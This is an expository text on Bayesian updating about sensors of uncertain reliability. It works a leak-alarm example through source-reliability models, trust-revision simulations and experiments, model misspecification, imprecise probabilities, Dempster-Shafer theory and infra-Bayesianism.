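Often the agent cannot check the sensor's readings against actual outcomes. A controller that has installed a second-hand leak alarm of unknown make, and cannot open the pipe, has only the alarm's readings and its own estimate of how likely a leak is. Even if the seller supplied a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, the controller might not believe them. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) identifies a single axiom, Homogeneity, that distinguishes agents that fully trust what they have been told about a source. It also describes the agents that keep the other axioms of Bayesian updating without this one.

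The best-known model of such a case comes from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In its basic form, a source is either perfectly reliable and always reports the truth, or it is a randomizer and reports "yes" with probability a, whatever the truth is. The agent does not know which kind it has. Reliability is therefore a fault variable, like the one for the robot's battery meter, but here the agent has to learn about both the fault and the state from the readings.

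Let h be the controller's probability of a leak and r its trust, meaning its probability that the alarm is reliable. Both kinds of alarm can say "yes" when there is a leak, but only a randomizer can say it when there is none:

P(yes | leak) = r + (1 − r) × a

P(yes | no leak) = (1 − r) × a.

The total probability of a "yes" is therefore h × r + (1 − r) × a, and Bayes' theorem gives

new h = h × [r + (1 − r) × a] / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

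new r = h × r / [h × r + (1 − r) × a].

(A reader who looks up the first formula in Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, will find a misplaced bracket in the main text, which turns (1 − r) × a into 1 − r × a. Their appendix has the correct form.)

Suppose the controller trusts the alarm with probability 0.8 and expects a random alarm to output "yes" half the time. The prior probability of a leak is 0.1, as before. A single "yes" from the alarm then raises the probability of a leak to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 and lowers trust in the alarm to 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.444.

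These two changes look odd together until one sees how the probability is spread over the four combinations:

| After one "yes" | Alarm reliable | Alarm random |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| No leak | 0 | 0.500 |

Before the reading, the condition of the pipe and the quality of the alarm were independent. Afterwards they are linked, because either a leak or a random alarm could have produced the "yes". If a crew finds a leak, the probability that the alarm is random falls from 0.556 to 0.111. If it finds none, the alarm must be random. Statisticians call it explaining away when evidence for one cause of an observation weakens the case for another.

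A reliable alarm outputs "yes" with probability h and a random one with probability a, so a "yes" lowers the controller's trust in the alarm when h is below a and raises it when h is above a. With a = 0.5, an alarm loses some trust whenever it reports something the controller thinks improbable.

The model assumes that the state does not affect reliability. Merdes and colleagues defend this assumption for ordinary claims, since if vaccines caused autism, that would not make a witness less reliable. They allow exceptions, such as the claim that people are prone to confirmation bias, which would make human witnesses less reliable if true. Sensors can be exceptions too, since steam from a leak can corrode the leak alarm's wiring.

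### A second reading from the same alarm

If the alarm says "yes" again, the probability of a leak rises to 0.654 and trust recovers to 0.615. A random alarm would have said "yes" twice only a quarter of the time, so consistency counts in the alarm's favour. Much depends on what the second reading comes from and on how the controller does the calculation:

| Readings | Probability of a leak | Trust in the first alarm |
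|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One "yes" | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| Second "yes", same alarm | 0.654 | 0.615 |
| Second "yes", same alarm, separate probabilities carried forward | 0.722 | 0.444 |
| Second "yes", from an independent alarm | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the fourth row, the controller stored only the probability of a leak (0.5) and the probability that the alarm is reliable (0.444), then put these two numbers back into the formulas. This treats state and reliability as independent again, so it gives a probability of 0.222 to the case where there is no leak but a perfect alarm reported one, which the first reading had ruled out. The second "yes" rules this case out again, so the controller counts the same evidence twice.

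The shortcut also makes the order of readings matter. Suppose the alarm reads "yes" once and "no" once. A perfect alarm cannot give both readings while the pipe stays the same, so trust should fall to zero and the probability of a leak should return to 0.1. A controller that carries forward the separate probabilities ends with a leak probability of 0.28 if the "yes" came first and 0.16 if the "no" came first.

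With a single alarm and a single pipe, the four numbers in the table of combinations are a complete belief state. The controller can update them after each reading and get the correct answer whatever order the readings arrive in. Merdes and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about this case when they argue that real agents can hardly avoid the shortcut because they would otherwise have to remember every past report and recompute from the start. Exact updating becomes difficult when many doubtful sources report on overlapping questions, because the joint distribution then grows quickly. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers such a case, in which each agent holds beliefs about the issues and about how unreliable every other agent is. The paper derives its updates from Bayes' theorem, but then replaces the exact posterior with a simpler one that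 keeps the two kinds of belief uncorrelated, so it drops the same link as the controller in the fourth row.

The last row of the table fits the variety-of-evidence thesis, a common view in the philosophy of science that positive results from several independent instruments support a hypothesis more than repeated positive results from one. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) tested the thesis with their model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* and found exceptions. Suppose trust is 0.2 and a random alarm gives "yes" 20% of the time. Two "yes" readings from one alarm then raise the probability of a leak from 0.1 to 0.45, while one "yes" from each of two independent alarms raises it only to 0.36. A random alarm would rarely give "yes" twice, so the second "yes" does a lot to restore trust in the alarm.

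Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* objects to treating unreliable sources as randomizers, and the exception depends on that treatment. In the model, a bad alarm's reading is a new coin toss at every look. If a bad alarm instead keeps showing its first reading, a second "yes" from it adds nothing, and the probability of a leak stays at 0.2 however often the controller looks. Independent alarms would still raise it to 0.36.

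The Bovens-Hartmann model's assumption that a reliable source is perfect also causes problems. The leak lamp shows red in 90% of leaks, so it is good but not perfect. If the controller checks it ten times during a leak, there is a 65% chance that the readings will not all agree. Under the model, the controller would then treat the lamp as useless and discard all ten readings.

### A sensor that may be systematically wrong

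Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows for degrees of reliability. A source reports the truth with the same probability x whether the claim is true or false, and the agent has a distribution τ over the possible values of x. A source is perfect if x is 1, useless if x is 0.5, and always wrong if x is 0, like a gauge with its scale mounted backwards. An agent that knew its gauge was always wrong could use it as well as a perfect one. Merdes and colleagues call a source anti-reliable if x is below 0.5.

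If the mean of τ is m, then P(yes | leak) = m and P(yes | no leak) = 1 − m. After a "yes",

new h = m × h / [m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)]

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [x × h + (1 − x) × (1 − h)] / [m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)].

The second formula shifts weight towards high values of x if the agent already thought a leak more likely than not, and towards low values otherwise. Simulations usually start from a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 1, which has a mean of 2/3. With h = 0.1, one "yes" raises the probability of a leak to 0.18 and lowers average trust from 0.667 to 0.545.

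These formulas are correct for one reading, but using them repeatedly involves the same shortcut as before. The exact answer for several readings of one pipe turns out to be simple. For this starting distribution, averaging over x gives

odds of a leak = prior odds × (number of "yes" readings + 1) / (number of "no" readings + 1).

An agent therefore needs to remember only two counts. Two "yes" readings give odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. The shortcut gives 0.21, so it underweights the evidence here, although it overweighted the evidence in the Bovens-Hartmann example.

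The exact formula also shows that a sensor of unknown accuracy can provide only limited evidence. Suppose the controller checks the alarm 1,000 times during one leak, and it reads "yes" 900 times. The odds of a leak are then 901/(9 × 101), or almost even. More checks with the same share of "yes" readings would not change this. An agent that assumed a fixed accuracy of 2/3 would be almost certain of the leak after a few dozen checks.

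The reason is that two explanations fit the readings equally well. Either there is a leak and the alarm is right 90% of the time, or there is no leak and the alarm is wrong 90% of the time. Both give a "yes" probability of 0.9 at every look, so no record of readings, however long, can distinguish them. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that different settings of a model predict the same data. The controller can learn from the readings that the accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, but to choose between these values it has only its prior probability of a leak and its prior trust in the alarm, which happen to cancel out in this example.

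### Simulations of agents that revise their trust

Merdes and colleagues tested how well simulated agents do when they revise their trust in a source as its reports arrive. Each agent received 10 reports from one source about one yes-or-no claim. The source's true accuracy and the base rate at which the claim was true each varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of the 441 combinations. They measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the agent's final probability for the claim and the truth (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false).

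One agent used Olsson's model and another used the Bovens-Hartmann model, both with the shortcut. A third kept its trust fixed at 0.66. A fourth, ideal agent knew the source's true accuracy. The first three started with a probability of 0.5 for the claim and an average trust in the source of about 2/3.

The three ordinary agents did almost equally well, so revising trust brought hardly any benefit. Von Sydow and colleagues report that, in the comparison of Olsson's model with fixed trust, the revising agent did slightly worse when the source was right more often than not. When the source was usually wrong, none of the three detected this, and all became confident of the wrong answer. The ideal agent formed accurate beliefs from the same reports.

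The Bovens-Hartmann agent could not have succeeded, because its model cannot represent a source that is systematically wrong. Olsson's model can, so its failure is more surprising, and it fails even when the calculation is exact and doesn't use the shortcut. Suppose there is a leak, the controller's prior is 0.5, and an always-wrong alarm says "no" ten times. By the formula above, the odds of a leak fall to 1 to 11, a probability of 0.08, while average trust rises from 0.667 to 0.86. Because the agent began by mildly trusting the alarm, each "no" made "no leak" more probable. The next "no" then agreed with what the agent believed, which raised its trust. Merdes and colleagues point out that starting with less trust doesn't solve the problem, since an agent whose average trust is exactly 0.5 learns nothing from the source.

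Knowing the base rate can help an agent decide whether to believe a sensor or distrust it. When the simulated agents used the true base rate as their prior, Olsson's model came close to the true accuracy wherever the base rate was near 0 or 1, and it did noticeably better than the other models with anti-reliable sources. If the prior probability of a leak is 0.99, ten "no" readings lower it only to 0.9 but cut average trust in the alarm to 0.23, so the controller correctly suspects that the alarm is unreliable.

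However, when sources were reliable and base rates were extreme, Olsson's agent did worse than the agent with fixed trust, and worse than it had done without knowing the base rate. The alarm example shows why. Suppose leaks have a prior probability of 0.01, one has just occurred, and a perfect alarm signals a leak ten times. The exact calculation puts the probability of a leak at only 0.1, and the controller concludes that the alarm is probably reversed. An agent with trust fixed at 2/3 would put the probability of a leak at 0.91. The reasoning that helps the agent detect false reports of common events also makes it distrust true reports of the rare events that warning systems are meant to detect.

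A controller that watches many pipes can also judge an alarm's accuracy by how often it gives a "yes". If leaks occur in 10% of the pipes, an alarm with an accuracy of 0.9 will give a "yes" in 18% of readings, while a reversed one with an accuracy of 0.1 will do so in 82%. The controller can therefore tell the two apart without anyone opening a pipe. This stops working at a base rate of one half, where every accuracy predicts "yes" half the time. It also relies on Olsson's assumption that the alarm is equally accurate in both states. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can vary independently, an alarm that gives a "yes" in 13.5% of readings might be as good as the leak lamp, or its readings might be random. Checking some of the pipes would settle which, so calibration against known outcomes is worthwhile even when outcomes are hard to get.

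Von Sydow and colleagues also simulated networks of 50 agents that could talk to each other over 50 steps about a claim that was always true. When data were right more often than not, agents that communicated formed accurate beliefs faster than isolated ones. Among those that communicated, agents that revised their trust led at first, but at an accuracy of 0.66 the fixed-trust agents overtook them. Some networks of trust-revising agents split into two camps with opposite beliefs, even though no agent had a motive to prefer one answer. Each camp had come to treat the other as more often wrong than right, so hearing the other side's view strengthened its own. Von Sydow and colleagues argue that if the data were right more often than not, an isolated agent with fixed trust would beat all the others in the very long run, because it is slow but has no feedback loop.

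### Whether learned trust does any work

Merdes and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the full model, which keeps the joint distribution. The model gives the same final belief whether the reports arrive one at a time or all at once. If they arrive all at once, the agent never calculates an intermediate level of trust, so the only level of trust that affects the belief is the one it started with. They therefore call whatever the agent learns about reliability along the way "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the belief. They conclude that the full model does not really describe how an agent learns to trust its sources.

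They are right that the controller never needs the figure of 0.444 for repeated reports on one question. But by the same argument, it doesn't need the intermediate probability of a leak either when all the reports arrive together. This is true of conditionalization in general. What the first reading taught the controller about the alarm also affects the weight of the second. The first "yes" multiplied the odds of a leak by 9, but the second multiplies them by only 1.9. This is because if there is no leak, the alarm must be random and would say "yes" again half the time, while if there is a leak, the alarm is probably reliable and would say "yes" again with probability 0.94.

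The objection fails altogether when the sensor reports on something new. Suppose the alarm has reported "yes" for the first pipe, and the controller moves it to a second pipe, where a leak also has a prior probability of 0.1 and is independent of any leak in the first. The alarm reports "yes" again. With the original trust of 0.8, the probability of a leak in the second pipe would be 0.5, and the controller should shut down. With the revised trust of 0.444, the probability is 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the controller should carry on. The revised trust is the only information the controller needs from the first pipe, and it changes the decision.

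The second "yes" also lowers the probability of a leak in the first pipe from 0.5 to 0.22, because an alarm that reports an improbable leak everywhere it is used is more likely to be random. A crew's check of the first pipe would give better evidence about the alarm. If the crew had found a leak, trust in the alarm would be 0.89, and a "yes" about the second pipe would make the probability of a leak in that pipe 0.65.

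*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) uses learned trust to decide which source to learn from next. Its learner must find the best of several actions, and can either try one itself or watch an expert of unknown skill. It keeps a joint posterior over how good the actions are and how the expert chooses. Its own trials provide evidence only about the actions, while the expert's results also provide evidence about the expert. The learner estimates how much it would learn from each source about which action is best, given its uncertainty about the expert, and uses the more informative one.

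### How people revise their trust

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's beliefs and trust affect each other as these models predict. In the first experiment, 99 people rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found a claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then learned who had made the claim, such as a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 other people, reliable sources raised the ratings by 2.23 and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73.

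Collins and colleagues take the falls as a sign that people sometimes treat a source as anti-reliable, which Olsson's model allows but the Bovens-Hartmann model does not. But people first rated the claim without knowing its source, and they may have assumed that someone reasonably sensible had made it. Learning that the source was poor would then remove that reason to believe the claim, and the rating would fall even if they considered the source merely uninformative.

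In a parallel pair of experiments, people rated the source's reliability before and after hearing the claim. Expected claims raised the rating by about half a point in both experiments. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points in the first experiment, which had 131 people, but by only an estimated 0.2 points in the repetition, which had 79. The data from the repetition were inconclusive about whether unexpected claims had any effect.

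The final experiment, with 416 people, is the closest to the case of the second pipe. People read that a source had said something expected or unexpected, then rated a new, unrelated claim by the same source. They rated the new claim 0.64 points higher if the first one had been expected, even though nobody asked them about reliability. This suggests that people revise their trust in a source and apply it to the next question without prompting.

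Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, studied several sources that agree. They asked 100 people how likely a stock market crash was within six months, and how reliable economists were at predicting one. The average answers were 0.32 and 0.60. Three economists then said in turn that they were completely certain of a crash. With these starting values and a = 0.5, the Bovens-Hartmann model predicts that trust in the first economist will fall to 0.49 after the first report, then rise to 0.66 and 0.73 as the second and third agree.

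People's answers followed this pattern. Their trust in the first economist fell after the first report, even though they now thought a crash more likely, and rose again with the later reports. The first economist had said nothing more in the meantime, so people were using new sources to revise their opinion of an old one. A second experiment with another 100 people found the same.

Madsen and colleagues then told people that the experts had all studied at the same school. If the school was a bad one, belief in the claim and trust in the experts both fell, as they should when sources share a fault. The second experiment did not specify how good the school was. People who learned that the experts had attended the same school lowered their belief and trust, while those who learned that the experts had attended different schools showed no clear fall in either. But for the crash, a direct comparison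 of the two groups found no clear difference in how far trust fell, so the evidence that people respond to the shared background itself is weaker there.

Trust barely changed for claims that people already thought likely. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018), an earlier version of the study, people gave a 0.77 probability that Norway's salmon population would grow. As three biologists predicted growth, people's trust in the first biologist went from 0.73 to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78, which was not a statistically significant change. If an unreliable biologist predicts growth with probability a = 0.5, the Bovens-Hartmann model predicts larger steps, to 0.81 and then 0.84. With a = 0.77, it predicts 0.73, 0.77 and 0.78, very close to people's answers. The researchers did not ask people what they thought a was, so the results cannot show whether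 people revise their trust too little or expect a biologist who is only guessing to predict growth.

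## When every sensor model the agent considers may be wrong

An agent that learns how far to trust a sensor still assumes that the sensor fits one of the models it is considering. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, for example, an alarm is either perfect or random. Statisticians call the agent's models misspecified when none of them matches the process that produces the readings. A bad prior matters less as readings accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified model, as Jewson explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026).

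### Settling on the closest wrong model

Suppose the pipe is sound, but a loose wire makes the leak lamp flash red or green at random with equal probability. The controller's model leaves out this fault and uses the usual rates for a red lamp, 0.9 with a leak and 0.05 without. Each red multiplies the odds of a leak by 18 and each green divides them by 9.5, so one red and one green together nearly double them. After ten looks, five of them red, the controller puts the probability of a leak at 0.73. After 20 looks, half of them red, it is 0.985, and after 100 the odds are about 8 trillion to 1. A working lamp would almost never produce such a mixture, with or without a leak, but the controller compares only those two explanations, and a leak makes the mixture less improbable.

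The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how bad each explanation is. If the lamp really shows red with probability q and a model puts that probability at p, the divergence of the model from the truth is

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero if the model is right. Otherwise, it is the average rate at which readings count against the model compared with the truth. For the flashing lamp, D is 0.51 for "leak" and 0.83 for "no leak", so each look adds 0.32 on average to the logarithm of the odds of a leak. If the wire made the lamp red less than about 43.8% of the time, "no leak" would have the lower D, and the controller would become certain that there was no leak even if the pipe were leaking.

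*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the classic result. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values that Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. Otherwise it may contain several, and the posterior need not settle on any distribution over them. A lamp that is red with a frequency exactly at the switching point would have this effect, because "leak" and "no leak" would be equally close to the truth. The controller would swing between near-certainty of a leak and near-certainty of no leak for as long as it kept looking.

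Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a modern version for much richer families of models. The theorem requires the readings to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The closest model must be at a finite divergence from that distribution, so it can't give probability zero to something that happens. The prior must put enough probability near the closest model, and the family must not be too complex for the amount of data. Under their conditions, an agent that fits a curve to noisy measurements will still find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise.

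Those conditions are stricter than the ones an agent needs when its model is correct, and simple problems can violate them. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which the right answer was a flat line at zero. About half the points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the line, but the model assumed the same noise everywhere. The flat line was the candidate closest to the truth, yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted badly. When they fitted only the noisy points, for which the model was correct, the same method did very well. They show this failure by experiment, not proof, and leave open how often real data behave this way.

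Even when the posterior settles on the closest model, that model may serve the agent badly. Divergence is an average of logarithms, and the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so a few readings that the model considers almost impossible can outweigh all the rest. This is why a gauge reading of 250 moved the Gaussian estimate so far in the earlier tracking example. Statisticians often replace the Gaussian with a distribution that has heavier tails. Jewson also describes methods that replace the log-likelihood with a loss function that limits the influence of outliers. These methods need an extra calibration step, because doubling a loss leaves the best parameter unchanged but makes the agent more confident in it.

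An agent that acts on a misspecified model may never settle on one action. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that much of the earlier work assumed that the agent's action converges, though sometimes it doesn't. Suppose the loose wire makes the lamp flash only when the pumps are running. The controller becomes convinced there is a leak and shuts the pumps down. The lamp then behaves normally and shows mostly green, so the controller decides there is no leak and restarts the pumps.

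### Giving the readings less weight

One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1 before combining it with the prior:

new P(H) ∝ P(H) × P(readings | H)^w.

Statisticians call this tempering and call w the learning rate. At w = 0 the agent ignores the readings, and at w = 1 it conditions on them as usual. With w = 0.5, a red lamp multiplies the odds of a leak by 4.2 instead of 18 and raises the probability of a leak to 0.32. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, a method that learns w from the data set w to about 0.4 at 100 data points and predicted very well.

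A fixed power does little for the flashing lamp, though. After 100 looks, w = 0.5 still leaves the odds of a leak at about a million to one. Tempering makes the controller grow confident more slowly but does not change which explanation fits the data better. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once an agent has a moderate or large amount of data and its posterior has concentrated, the choice of power makes almost no difference to its predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Predictions that were badly calibrated because the model was wrong stay badly calibrated. With little data, the power can still matter.

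Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let the power shrink as data accumulate. Their agent does not condition on the exact readings it received. It supposes that some corrupting process has altered a set of ideal readings, and conditions on the ideal ones being close to the ones it has. With closeness measured by a form of Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is approximately the same as treating n readings as if they were only

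1 / (1/n + 1/α)

readings, which never exceeds α. The agent picks α according to how much corruption it expects.

In one example, experimenters test whether an outcome has probability exactly 0.5, and expect corruption to shift the observed frequency by about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1,250. If the true probability is 0.5 but corruption shifts the observed frequency to 0.51, an ordinary Bayesian eventually rejects the correct hypothesis, while one using the coarsened posterior keeps favouring it however many results come in. If the observed frequency is instead 0.56, both reject 0.5.

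The controller could choose α = 2, so that any number of looks counts for at most two. For the flashing lamp, the probability of a leak then levels off at about 0.17, and the plant keeps running. But a working lamp can't make the controller sure of a real leak. With nine reds in every ten looks, the probability levels off at about 0.93, and a single red gives only 0.43. Miller and Dunson accept that the posterior is less concentrated than it should be if there is less corruption than expected.

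No method for choosing the power is generally accepted. Jewson lists methods that match the information in an experiment, or that aim for intervals that contain the truth at their stated rate. Another proposal is to use a posterior predictive check to pick the power whose predictions look most like the data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this cannot work in the standard Gaussian linear model. If the noise level is known, every power passes the check equally well. If it is unknown and the agent uses a standard uninformative prior, the check selects the same power whatever the data are.

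### Keeping some probability for an unknown model

The controller could also reserve some probability for the lamp working in a way it hasn't thought of, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. But a catch-all doesn't specify how likely the lamp is to show red. Suppose the controller reserves 0.05 for it and still gives a leak a prior of 0.1. After one red, the probability of a leak could be anywhere from 0.49, if a lamp that works in an unknown way shows red only when there is no leak, to 0.68, if it shows red only when there is one. Both are above the threshold of 0.3, so the uncertainty doesn't change the controller's decision here.

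Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, build this into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the agent separates it from the catch-all and keeps the probability ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. If an engineer suggests a loose wire, the controller can add that hypothesis without starting again, and 100 evenly mixed readings would make a loose wire overwhelmingly more probable than a normal lamp.

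*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this openness removes the guarantee that the agent's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. An endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored to the readings so far, can keep drawing the agent away from the true one. The paper's fix is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old readings. An agent that follows it would have to test the loose-wire theory on new readings, even though the old ones prompted the theory.

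### Acting on a set of probabilities

A catch-all leaves the agent with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Another approach starts from such a range. Suppose the controller knows the lamp's hit rate but knows only that its false-alarm rate f lies between 0.02 and 0.2. It can keep one probability function for each possible f and conditionalize all of them on the red reading:

P(leak | red) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9 × f).

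The results range from 0.833 at f = 0.02 to 0.333 at f = 0.2. All of them are above 0.3, so the controller should shut down without needing a more exact value of f. If f could be as high as 0.3, the lowest result would be 0.25, and the right action would depend on f.

A standard Bayesian would put a distribution over f and use its mean. If every value from 0.02 to 0.3 is equally likely, the mean is 0.16, the probability of a leak is 0.38, and the controller shuts down. Advocates of sets, or imprecise probabilities, reply that the controller has no grounds for that distribution and that a different one could reverse the decision.

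They still need a rule for cases of disagreement. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an act is permissible if it is best according to at least one member of the set. In the example, carrying on is best if the probability of a leak is 0.25 and shutting down is best if it is 0.833, so both are permissible. This rule reflects the disagreement but leaves the controller without an answer. A second rule is to choose the act with the lowest worst-case expected cost. That figure is 83.3 for carrying on and 30 for shutting down, so the controller shuts down.

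The permissive rule can lead an agent into a sure loss. Suppose somebody offers the controller 30 for a contract under which it pays out 100 if there is a leak. Selling is permissible, because the contract is worth only 25 at the lower end of the range. If somebody then offers to sell the same contract back for 80, buying is also permissible, because it is worth 83.3 at the upper end. After both trades the controller has lost 50, whether or not there is a leak. Defenders answer that the agent should apply the rule to whole plans, and that selling and then buying back is not the best plan under any member of the set. But the agent then has to stick to its plan when the second offer comes, even though the rule would permit accepting that offer on its own.

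The objection to the worst-case rule is that it is overcautious. Suppose there is no lamp, and the controller knows only that the probability of a leak is between 0.01 and 0.35. Keeping the plant running has an expected loss of up to 35, which exceeds the loss of 30 from shutting it down, so the rule keeps the plant permanently shut. If the probability is really 0.01, the controller is accepting a loss of 30 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

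One reply is that the set is too wide, and the controller should drop extreme values that its records make implausible. Another is that the agent should minimize its largest regret, where regret is the difference between the expected cost of an act and that of the best act available. In this example, shutting down has a regret of up to 29 (30 against 1) and carrying on has a regret of up to 5 (35 against 30), so the agent keeps the plant running. With the red lamp and the range from 0.25 to 0.833, an agent using the same rule shuts it down. But under this rule, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two. The worst-case rule seems easier to defend when the high end of the range rests on evidence and the loss would be hard to recover from.

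### Discounting a doubtful report

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents ignorance by letting an agent assign weight, or mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose a controller thinks an alarm has a 0.8 chance of working, and the alarm reports a leak. In a step called discounting, the controller puts a mass of 0.8 on "leak" and the other 0.2 on "leak or no leak", because a broken alarm gives it no information.

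Dempster's rule then combines the report with the prior. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, assigns the product to whatever the two have in common, discards products that contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

| | Report: leak (0.8) | Report: leak or no leak (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: leak (0.1) | leak, 0.08 | leak, 0.02 |
| Prior: no leak (0.9) | contradiction, 0.72 | no leak, 0.18 |

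The probability of a leak is therefore 0.10/0.28, or 0.357. The method seems to need no assumption about how a broken alarm behaves. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, derive formulas for many kinds of unreliable source in a common framework, which makes it possible to check this:

| Behaviour of a broken alarm | Leak, after a report of a leak | Leak, after a report of no leak |
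|---|---|---|
| Unknown (Dempster-Shafer) | 0.357 | 0.022 |
| Always reports a leak | 0.357 | 0 |
| Reports a leak half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0.012 |

Whether the controller gets a report of a leak or of no leak, the method gives the same answer as a Bayesian who assumes that a broken alarm always gives that report. No single sensor model covers both cases, since a broken alarm can't always report a leak and also always report no leak.

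A set of probabilities represents the same ignorance more explicitly. If a broken alarm ignores the pipe and reports a leak with some unknown probability, the probability of a leak after such a report can be anywhere from 0.357 to 1. Dempster-Shafer theory gives the lowest value in this range. At a trust of 0.8, the controller shuts down whichever value in this range is correct. At a trust of 0.7, Dempster-Shafer theory gives 0.27 and the controller carries on, while the model with a random alarm gives 0.39 and the controller shuts down. Haenni and Hartmann decline to name a right model and say the choice depends on the application and the information available.

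Critics also object that Dempster's rule throws away contradictions between sources. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of a brain tumour and 0.01 of meningitis. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to meningitis. The rule makes meningitis certain because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. Much of the fault lies with the inputs, since each doctor gave no chance to the diagnosis the other favoured. If the agent treats each doctor as 0.9 reliable, the rule gives tumour and concussion about 0.47 each and meningitis about 0.01.

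Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the same ideas, represents an opinion as three numbers that sum to 1 (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) together with a base rate a. The agent adds a × uncertainty to its belief to get a probability. Opinions correspond to beta distributions, so they also show how much evidence supports an estimate. For the lamp that was red in 18 of 20 known leaks, the belief that it catches a leak is 18/22, the disbelief 2/22 and the uncertainty 2/22. With a base rate of one half, the estimated hit rate is 0.864, the same as before.

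When an agent discounts a report by its trust in the sensor, that trust should already take the report into account. Suppose the controller discounts a report of a leak by a trust of 0.8. Its opinion is then 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty, and with a base rate of 0.1 the probability of a leak is 0.82, far above 0.357. This is right if 0.8 is the probability that the alarm is working given that it has reported a leak. If 0.8 was the controller's trust before the report, 0.82 is far too high, because an improbable report should have lowered that trust first.

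### When every reading widens the range

When an agent uses a set of probability functions, the range of probabilities it gives to a leak can widen after every possible reading, although under any single function a leak cannot become more probable after every reading. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

Suppose the prior probability of a leak is exactly 0.1. A new alarm is right with the same probability whether or not there is a leak, but the controller knows only that this accuracy is between 0.1 and 0.9, because the alarm may be wired backwards. Whether the alarm shows red or green, the probability of a leak lies between 0.012 and 0.5. Before looking, the controller would carry on, with an expected loss of 10. After seeing either colour, its worst-case expected loss from carrying on is 50, so under the worst-case rule it shuts down, with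 a loss of 30. It would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 20 to avoid looking at the alarm.

Critics take this as a reason to reject sets of probabilities, since free information should not make an agent worse off. Defenders reply that the wider range accurately describes what the controller knows. It has a reading that bears strongly on whether the pipe is leaking, but it can't tell whether the reading makes a leak more or less probable. The upper limit of 0.5 also comes from the alarm with an accuracy of 0.9 after red and from the one with an accuracy of 0.1 after green, and no single member of the set makes a leak more probable after both colours.

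That reply supports the controller's beliefs, but the choice still looks bad. The controller could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before it looks at the alarm. "Carry on whatever the alarm shows" has a loss of 10 under every member of the set, while "shut down if red" has a loss of up to 33.6. Ignoring the alarm is clearly better, but a controller that updates each member separately will want to abandon that plan as soon as it sees the alarm's colour.

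### An agent inside the world it models

Misspecification is unavoidable for some agents, such as a controller whose computer is part of the plant it controls. A complete model of the plant would have to include the computer and the model stored in it, and the computer generally doesn't have enough memory for that. Even with unlimited memory, a model that predicted the controller's own action could be wrong, because the controller could look up the prediction and do something else. Yet the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

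Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism for this problem in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum in 2020. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one. It can specify a few regularities, such as "the lamp catches at least 80% of leaks", and leave the rest open, including everything too complicated for the agent to model. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. If the real environment is in the set, the policy's expected utility is at least that high, even though the agent has never represented that environment exactly.

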